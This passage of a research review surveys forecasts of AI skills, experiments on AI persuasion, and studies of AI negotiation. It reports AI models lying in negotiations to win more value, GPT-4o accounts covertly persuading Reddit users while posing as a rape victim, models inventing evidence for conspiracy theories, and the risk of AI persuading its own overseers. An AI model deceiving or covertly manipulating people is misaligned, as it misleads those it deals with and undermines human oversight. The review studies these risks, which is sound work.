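Altman had recently acknowledged an error about the order in which AI would master skills. A week before the post, Jones (2023) quoted him in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* as saying that creativity had been easier for AI than people thought. Many people had expected machines to take over routine work first and creative work much later.

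### What AI researchers expected

The largest set of task-by-task forecasts comes from surveys that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers each estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. Respondents gave three pairs of dates and probabilities for each task. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

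Some tasks correspond to parts of the five skills. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing each of two such tasks within ten years. One was finding and fixing a security hole in open-source software with more than 100,000 users, and the other was beating the best players of StarCraft 2, a strategy game in which players prepare and hide surprise attacks. Respondents thought it would take 19 years for AI to be able to run a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. This implies that AI would be able to fix security flaws at least nine years before it could do this research.

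No task involved persuasion or negotiation. The closest match was retail sales, one of four occupations in a separate question. Still, in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 79% of the researchers asked rated the manipulation of public opinion a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years.

The researchers' biggest known error was in mathematics. They predicted that AI would take 27 years to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, longer than for any other task on the list. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that a follow-up survey in December 2024 put the date at about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about three years after the first forecast.

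The researchers misjudged the order of progress as well as its speed. If that solution counts, the wait was about nine times shorter than they had expected. They had also expected it to take 17 years for AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home. If that wait had shrunk by the same factor, robots would have been wiring houses in 2025, but electricians still do that work. The researchers may have ranked the tasks by how hard they are for people. AI has an advantage with proofs because a computer can check them, whereas a robot learning to wire a house has to practise on physical walls.

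Researchers also changed their minds about the order between surveys. From 2022 to 2023, they moved 21 of 32 repeated tasks earlier and 11 later. The average shift was one year earlier, with a standard deviation of two years, so many tasks moved relative to one another. AI Impacts reported that the forecast for automating the job of AI researcher moved about 25 years earlier. However, Grace and colleagues note in the published version that 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had later forecasts in the newer surveys.

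The wording of questions affected how soon respondents expected AI to master tasks, but it probably had less effect on the order they predicted. When respondents had to name the year in which AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, their combined answer was 17 years away. When they gave probabilities for fixed years, the combined answer was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues used both wordings for every task, so much of this bias should cancel out when comparing tasks.

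### AI 2027 and the recent forecasts

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicts that AI will automate coding, then AI research, and that these automated researchers will then build superintelligence, all within 2027. It implies that skills far from software, such as negotiation, will become superhuman near the end of this sequence, when automated research has improved AI at nearly everything.

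In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one year from automated coding to superintelligence would take about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo put that period between late 2027 and mid-2029 if the pace holds, but they expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it.

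A uniform slowdown would leave the order unchanged, but progress has been uneven. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, although overall progress was behind it. Todd notes that the scenario predicted revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The scenario's main claim about order remains untested, because the predictions graded so far concern events that come before coding is automated in the scenario.

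Todd compared 18 months of forecasts from several groups. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
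| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
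| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects |

Todd traces the early misses to two mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, but Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the older trend and the faster one. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that has doubled a very low score may be much closer to a high one than it seems.

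Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. They were closer on the use of AI at work, and right about GDP and employment, which depend on millions of people changing how they work. These measures have different units, so the errors are not strictly comparable, but the pattern is consistent with skills coming earlier where answers can be checked and later where progress needs many people's cooperation.

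Todd made one clear mistake about order within mathematics, which was to expect a longer gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-level problem by December 2027. The gap turned out to be short, which is encouraging for automated research in general. But mathematicians can check a new proof line by line, and alignment researchers have no comparable way to check a new idea for making a future model safe.

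## Is AI already more persuasive than people?

In text conversations, the best AI systems now change people's minds more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do. In everyday use their effect seems much smaller, because people rarely have a long conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. Randomised experiments support both findings.

### Older models and single messages

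Studies up to early 2025 suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants. AI was more persuasive by only 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.09, so the true difference could easily be zero. But the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and most of the comparisons used a single written message, which gives the persuader no chance to answer an objection.

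The seven studies disagreed widely. Tadepalli attributes most of the disagreement to the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation, and uses this to explain why frontier models in live conversation have since become more persuasive than people. The explanation is plausible, but the analysis behind it is weak. It fits five factors to only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting chance patterns in the data. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

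### AI against champion debaters

The strongest evidence that AI has overtaken skilled people at persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which found AI more persuasive than debaters and canvassers. The revised version reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data.

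In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Each was then randomly assigned an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, for a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

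The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top 10% to compete against AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with AI. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and each had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

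| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could read the AI's instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The table may understate how much coaching helped, because its last row compares the debaters only with the AI's results in the coaching experiment. Measured against those same results, the AI's lead was 6.0 points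 before coaching and fell by almost a third.

No individual person was more persuasive than AI was on average. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. Among participants who started out against a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group of persuaders.

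The June version of the paper called AI a better persuader than the "most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit", as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). The revised version limits the conclusion to text conversation and to the experts tested, and says that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

### Why AI won

AI seems to have won by saying more. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds over each, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

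The limit also cut the checkable factual claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Participants who talked to the slower AI gave it much lower ratings for the strength of its arguments and how much they learned, but the drop in how well they felt understood was smaller.

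The experiment changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. It also did not vary the number of claims separately, and a long list of facts might persuade partly by making its author seem like an expert. Still, the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as coached debaters, so its arguments were probably about as good as theirs. The rest of the AI's advantage came from having time to make more arguments.

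The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner had said something false. If this is right, AI should be about as good at talking people into false beliefs as it is at talking them out of false beliefs.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model that argued either for or against it. GPT-4o with its normal safeguards raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. However,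 arguing against the theories produced more very large changes of mind, and a follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the increase in belief.

Simply telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of promotion to a 4.6-point increase in belief, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points. Sometimes the model started looking for true evidence and ended up arguing against the theory. When it kept promoting the theory, it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

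The last of their experiments used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when asked to. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14 points. This drop shows that GPT-5.2 could persuade, so it differed from the other models in its willingness to promote the theories. These experiments had no human persuaders, so they do not show whether AI is better than people at spreading falsehoods.

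### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's survey answer is easier than changing what they do. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

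Linch objects that giving away a fraction of a pound reveals little about real decisions to donate. The firm's own record supports the objection, since it had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Participants were also giving away money they had only just received. The result is good evidence that AI can affect behaviour, but AI's threefold advantage might not hold for larger sums.

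Opinion experiments are also a poor guide to which conversations will lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found that AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Costello and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory. Debunking cut the share who said they would share a post supporting the theory by about 24 percentage points. Promotion raised that share by no more than about nine points with any of the models, even though it had changed private beliefs about as much as debunking had.

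Elections are a harder test, since many voters have firm loyalties. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary on the study. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and the researchers measured stated preferences rather than votes.

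The effects also fade. About a third of the change in the election study remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

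### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments began by putting people in front of a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and image tools, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The assistant could raise the subject at most once per session, and only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs.

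The covert campaign shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero. Another group used an unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have moved about 1% of the vote and the open conversation 21%.

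Many people in the covert group never saw the argument. After five weeks the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of them, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to its home page. By the end, 40% had still not seen a mention. Basic income was also a favourable choice of subject because it is relevant to work and money. Only 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration.

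Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assistant's argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had been as effective as the open conversation, the average shift would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations.

The actual shift was less than a fifth of that, so the covert arguments must also have been much weaker. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, while the chatbot in the open conversation wrote 212 words. This fits the finding that AI persuades by giving a lot of information, since a passing remark can't include dozens of facts.

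Timing also accounts for some of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight away, but many people in the covert group had heard the argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, which is twice the figure for the whole group but still well below 0.36. This comparison is only suggestive, because those people may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

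The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The experiments with debaters measure what AI can do with someone's full attention, while Velez and colleagues measure how often a chatbot gets that attention and what it can achieve with a brief mention. An AI company could make its chatbot try harder to persuade, but users might notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

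A determined company might still influence users more than this. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade. It could also steer users on many subjects at once, although that would give outside auditors more to find. Even a small effect could decide a close election if the chatbot had enough users.

### Do gains in tests carry over to the world?

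Tadepalli sees persuasion as a test case for AI progress. AI has improved fastest at tasks that are easy to check, and a central question is whether it will improve as much at tasks that are hard to score, such as choosing a research direction. There is usually little evidence on this, because skills that are hard to score in tests are also hard to score in the real world. Persuasion is unusual because there are both careful experiments and real campaigns to learn from. Tadepalli argues that AI has done extremely well in the experiments but had almost no visible effect in the campaigns, so people should be cautious about expecting progress in other hard-to-score skills.

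Much of Tadepalli's evidence comes from the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it Republican money. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. He also points to covert influence campaigns run from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

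This evidence is weaker than it looks. AI's lead over experts comes from conversation, and advertisements are one-way messages. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. OpenAI's first report is from 2024 and describes campaigns that used much older models. The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports Tadepalli's conclusion far better because it had a control group.

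A more basic problem is that we may not be able to infer much about other skills from the gap. Tadepalli's own explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy, because participants have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. A canvasser, by contrast, has to stop people from closing the door. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes much the same argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), which says that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

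Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. The AI's side of the conversation costs very little, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people, so the total falls by only a quarter to a half.

If attention is the main obstacle, AI's skill at persuasion did carry over to the real world, but the tests had left out the step of winning people's attention. One real-world case supports this reading. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of human users. They also lied freely, in one case posing as a rape victim, and the experiment caused an outcry. People on that forum ask for arguments, so the AI already had their attention.

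The lesson for other skills is therefore narrower than Tadepalli suggests. The difficulty of getting strangers to stop and listen limits AI persuasion, but it would not hold back an AI doing research. Tests of research may omit other steps, though, such as choosing a question worth asking, and Epoch AI's trial of real work found weaknesses of that kind.

AI might also find ways to be persuasive that debates do not measure. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that benefits both them and the persuader, and then show them true evidence that it does. An AI that was exceptionally good at finding such opportunities could be very influential without trickery, and people would have a reason to listen to it. This kind of persuasion is closer to negotiation than to debate, and none of the experiments above let the AI choose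 what to propose.

### Voice, relationships and people in power

The experiments with experts all used text, which suits AI. A debater typed 54 words in 95 seconds, but could have said nearly 240 at an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute. AI would lose much of its speed advantage if both sides had to talk, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud. A friendly voice or a face may also make people more persuasive, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. They leave voice and face-to-face conversation to future research.

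Their persuaders and participants were also strangers. AI's lead over strangers may not extend to a friend or a family doctor, who can draw on years of trust. An AI companion that someone talks to every day could also build up trust, though. The covert campaign gives a little evidence, since it lasted eight weeks and followed a month of ordinary use. Its effect did not clearly grow over time, and people who trusted the assistant more were not reliably more affected. But the assistant raised its subject so rarely that the campaign hardly tested how persuasive a trusted companion could be if it pushed harder.

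None of these experiments involved government officials or the people who oversee AI systems. Officials often know their subject, have advisers and can take weeks over a decision. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among the less informed), but they too were members of the public with nothing at stake.

The main obstacle to AI persuasion in politics is getting people's attention. That hardly protects people who oversee AI, because they have to read what it writes, often at length, to check its work. They may still be harder to persuade than survey volunteers, since they can be on guard against being misled and can use other software to check claims. How much harder they are to persuade matters for any safety plan that relies on human oversight.

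### Which threshold has AI passed?

In text conversations between strangers, AI has passed the first threshold, matching professionals in tests. It has also passed the second, beating the best people in tests, as far as anyone has been able to identify them. AI clearly beat world-class debaters and experienced canvassers, though a great salesperson or politician might still beat it. The experiments began in October 2025, so AI reached this level by early 2026 at the latest.

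Linch accepts that AI beats expert persuaders in narrow experiments, but rates its overall persuasive ability lower, between the median person and the median professional. That rating covers diplomacy, building relationships and founding new ideologies as well as changing minds in text conversations. Linch also gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of influence in the world than to the experiments. That is a reasonable way to judge AI's present influence but a poor way to judge its skill, because even a very persuasive chatbot will have little influence if few people listen to it.

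AI has not passed the third threshold, changing outcomes in the world. The donations and petition signatures were real, but they came from people who had joined a paid study, and the Reddit accounts were arguing with people who had asked for opposing arguments. No one has yet traced an election result to AI persuasion. A campaign could provide much better evidence by having AI text voters in randomly chosen districts, then comparing the votes there with those in the other districts.

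## Can AI negotiate as well as trained people?

When two parties negotiate by text, good AI models do about as well as business students who have just taken a negotiation course. The evidence is thinner than for persuasion. Researchers have not yet tested AI against the best human negotiators, and in several experiments models conceded more than they needed to.

### How negotiation is scored

Suppose someone is selling a used van, and a dealer has already offered $8,000 for it. That offer is the seller's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). Another buyer could get an equally good van elsewhere for $10,000. Any price between $8,000 and $10,000 leaves both the seller and this buyer better off than walking away, and this range is called the zone of possible agreement.

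Each side's surplus is what it gains compared with its best alternative:

sᵢ = uᵢ − bᵢ

Here uᵢ is the deal's value to party i, and bᵢ is the value of that party's best alternative. The two surpluses add up to the total pie, P = s₁ + s₂, and each side's share is sᵢ/P. At a price of $9,500 the seller gains $1,500 and the buyer $500, so the pie is $2,000 and the seller takes 75% of it. A different price would change the shares but not the size of the pie.

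Terms other than price can make the pie bigger. If handing over the van two weeks later would save the seller $600 and cost the buyer only $100, the delay adds $500. At a price of $9,250, the seller then gains $1,850 and the buyer $650, so both do better than before. If $2,500 is the largest pie available, the first deal captured 80% of it. Negotiation researchers call enlarging the pie "creating value" and taking a share of it "claiming value", and someone can be good at one and bad at the other.

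### Models against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI models with people. It uses cases adapted from MBA negotiation courses. Each side receives private instructions that set out what every term is worth to it and what happens if talks fail. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds. The study includes 167 sessions with people and more than 25,000 between AI models.

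The test of value creation was a negotiation over a job offer, covering salary, start date, location and other terms. Pairs of students achieved 0.874 of the maximum joint value on average, while pairs of GPT-5 copies achieved 0.960. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students, but six of the 13 models did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.800. Extra prompts then made the models track the other side's priorities and plan each round. With these prompts, Opus 4.5 rose to 0.903 and no model did significantly worse than the students.

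These averages leave out sessions without a valid deal. GPT-5 failed once in 20 attempts, and counting that failure as zero would lower its average to 0.91, still above the students' average. Grok 4 failed twice, and its average would fall from 0.943 to 0.85, slightly below theirs. Two copies of one model may also find good trades more easily than two strangers, because they reason alike.

Students also negotiated directly with GPT-5. In one case, they were selling a small property and negotiated only the price. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the $200,000 pie across the 68 sessions in the main analysis. But the students always played the seller, so the result reflects both skill and any effect of playing the buyer, which could be large. In a similar price case where AI models played both sides, Zhu and colleagues' statistical model implies that one role would get about 62% of the pie between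 equally skilled negotiators. The same edge for buyers in the property case would account for GPT-5's whole lead, while the same edge for sellers would mean GPT-5 was better than the result suggests.

The second case was another job offer, with students playing both roles. They had just received coaching on deals with several issues, and GPT-5 had the planning prompts. The students took 53.8% of the pie in 40 balanced sessions (confidence interval 44.5% to 62.9%). The experiment was large enough to detect only a medium or large difference, so the two sides may have been equally good, or either may have been somewhat better.

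Trained students are a reasonable stand-in for professional negotiators. Professionals did not significantly outperform them in a 2011 comparison by Herbst and Schwarz, which Zhu and colleagues cite. On that evidence, GPT-5, released in August 2025, roughly reached the first threshold of arrival, which is matching professionals in tests. The experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders began two months later, so the tests can't show whether AI reached that threshold first in negotiation or persuasion.

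### Lies and sums

Zhu and colleagues measured lying by having an AI judge compare the models' messages with the facts of each case. Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32 and Grok 4 about 11. Many models lied more when price was the only term under negotiation. Sonnet 4.5 went from 23 lies per 100 messages to 50, perhaps because the other side cannot check a claim about costs or a rival quote.

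In deals with several issues, a model that told one more lie per message than its opponent won about three percentage points more of the total value. Models that the judge rated as better partners for repeat business won less. These are correlations, but they suggest that training a model only to win a larger share could teach it to lie.

Models have become much better at arithmetic. GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its own final deal only 5% of the time, while GPT-5.2 always did. Many models also had trouble knowing when to refuse a deal. In a case where no acceptable deal existed, 83 of 232 models failed to walk away in at least one of their six attempts.

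### Agents that bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiators with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's staff told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a budget of $100. Their AI agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without human approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The staff later exchanged the items, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

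Anthropic also ran three unofficial copies of the market. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, an advantage of roughly 12–13% on an average price of about $20. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and for $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

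People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had used both models and ranked their results, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, but a sample of 28 could also miss a real preference. A few dollars on a second-hand item is easy to overlook, so people might be more alert when selling a house.

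A more capable model does not always negotiate better terms. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When two OpenAI models bargained, the more capable one got the better terms. This pattern did not hold between models from different companies, and Alibaba's top model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' top models. Capability more consistently helped models avoid bad mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

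### Concessions and tricks

Groups of AI agents can gain as much from trade as groups of people without bargaining hard. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, a sale can make both better off. In the medium-difficulty version of the game, groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62% of the possible gains and groups of people captured 59%. The models did this by making generous offers that the other models usually accepted, while people made fairer-looking offers and refused more often. A simple program that estimated the other players' values and pushed for its own gain captured 74–80%, depending on the version of the game.

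People and models never played each other in this experiment, so it does not show whether people would exploit the models' generosity. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models have shown a related weakness.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some runs they told the seller which terms mattered most to the buyer. A good negotiator would use this information to concede terms it cared little about and ask for something valuable in return. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the buyer's priorities, but they often gave the buyer what it wanted without doing this. The buyer ended up better off and the informed seller worse off than when neither was told the other's priorities. Making each model name a concession and a demand before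 every offer did not make the final deals more efficient.

The experiment used two open-weight models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Stronger models may do better, since GPT-5 did about as well as the students it faced in a job negotiation that rewarded this kind of exchange. Still, understanding what someone wants and profiting from that knowledge are evidently separate abilities, so a test of understanding can overstate how well a model negotiates.

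AI negotiators can also be too trusting. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by MIT researchers, in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained with one another. Friendly agents reached more deals, but when a deal was reached they got less of the value and forceful agents got more. *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (MIT Sloan, 2026) covers more than 180,000 negotiations and reports that other agents routinely walked away from an agent whose author had told it to be ruthless.

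One of the strongest entries tricked its opponents into revealing private information. If the van's seller learns that the buyer would pay up to $10,000, for example, the seller can hold out for $9,900 and take 95% of the pie. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the competition is weak evidence of how easily someone could trick a current model.

These weaknesses matter less when AI acts as a go-between. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised one, which took effect only if both accepted. Both sides accepted 87% of the time, and participants offered a revision were more satisfied with their final agreement than those in the control group. The revisions rarely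 changed the price and mostly added other terms. The control group had no second round, so part of the benefit may have come from having another chance to improve the deal.

### Newer models and real contracts

Most of these experiments used models that are now at least a year old. Studies of newer models compare them with other AI systems or simulated suppliers rather than with people.

| Study | Models | Negotiated with |
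|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | AI, and people in a smaller trial |
| Qian and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | AI |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 | AI |
| Anthropic, first market | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | AI |
| Liang and Xu | Nine models, including GPT-5.2 | AI |
| Zhu and colleagues | 13 models, including GPT-5.2 | AI, and students (GPT-5 only) |

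*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) includes haggling with simulated suppliers as part of running an online shop for a year. On its scale, accepting a supplier's opening price scores 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 18 models at 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 lowest at 0.596, and no model got prices down to the suppliers' costs. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that ranks AI models at bargaining and nine other games and can add new models as they come out. The models played only each other, so the rankings do not show how they would do against a person.

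Newer models still make basic mistakes. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it had information on what the item was worth to it. A safeguard in the experiment blocked these trades. A company that lets AI sign contracts could add the same protection cheaply, since a program can check whether a deal is worse than no deal.

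According to MIT Sloan, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI to handle supplier deals at scale. Walmart started in 2022 with contracts that were not worth a person's time to renegotiate one by one, as Vaccaro and colleagues note. The alternative for such small contracts is often no negotiation at all, so even a mediocre AI negotiator can be useful. AI was therefore affecting real contracts, a modest version of the third threshold, about three years before GPT-5 matched trained students. AI has still not been shown to have passed the second threshold, which would require a contest with the best human negotiators.

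### What classroom deals leave out

Most of these tests involve two parties, but important agreements often involve many. Ten countries negotiating a treaty can form 45 pairs and more than a thousand groups of two or more. A bargain that suits two of them can collapse when a third makes one a better offer, so a negotiator has to track possible alliances as well as the terms.

Classroom negotiators also have little reason to protect their reputation. A model that lies about a rival quote in *PieArena* never has to negotiate again with an opponent who remembers the lie, but a real supplier who discovers one may demand proof of everything next year. Reputation could matter more for AI than for people, because many customers may use copies of the same model. If one opponent finds a trick that works on the model, others can use it against every copy.

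The tests also calculate each side's payoff as if both had carried out the agreed terms. In practice the van might arrive late or with a hidden fault, and the buyer might have to go to court. Countries often have no court that can force another country to comply, so they need inspections that would reveal cheating, penalties they are willing to impose, and terms that each government will still want to honour after an election. Plans to use AI to help countries reach treaties on AI safety would depend on these parts of negotiation, which the classroom cases do not test.

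Finally, negotiators in a classroom case are told exactly what every outcome is worth. Real clients may not know, or may not explain it well. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of staff after chatting with each person for about five minutes. The agents' rankings of the books agreed with the staff's own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. A government would have much more to explain to its agent, and its ministries and legislature might disagree about what the country wants.

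## How good is AI at strategy?

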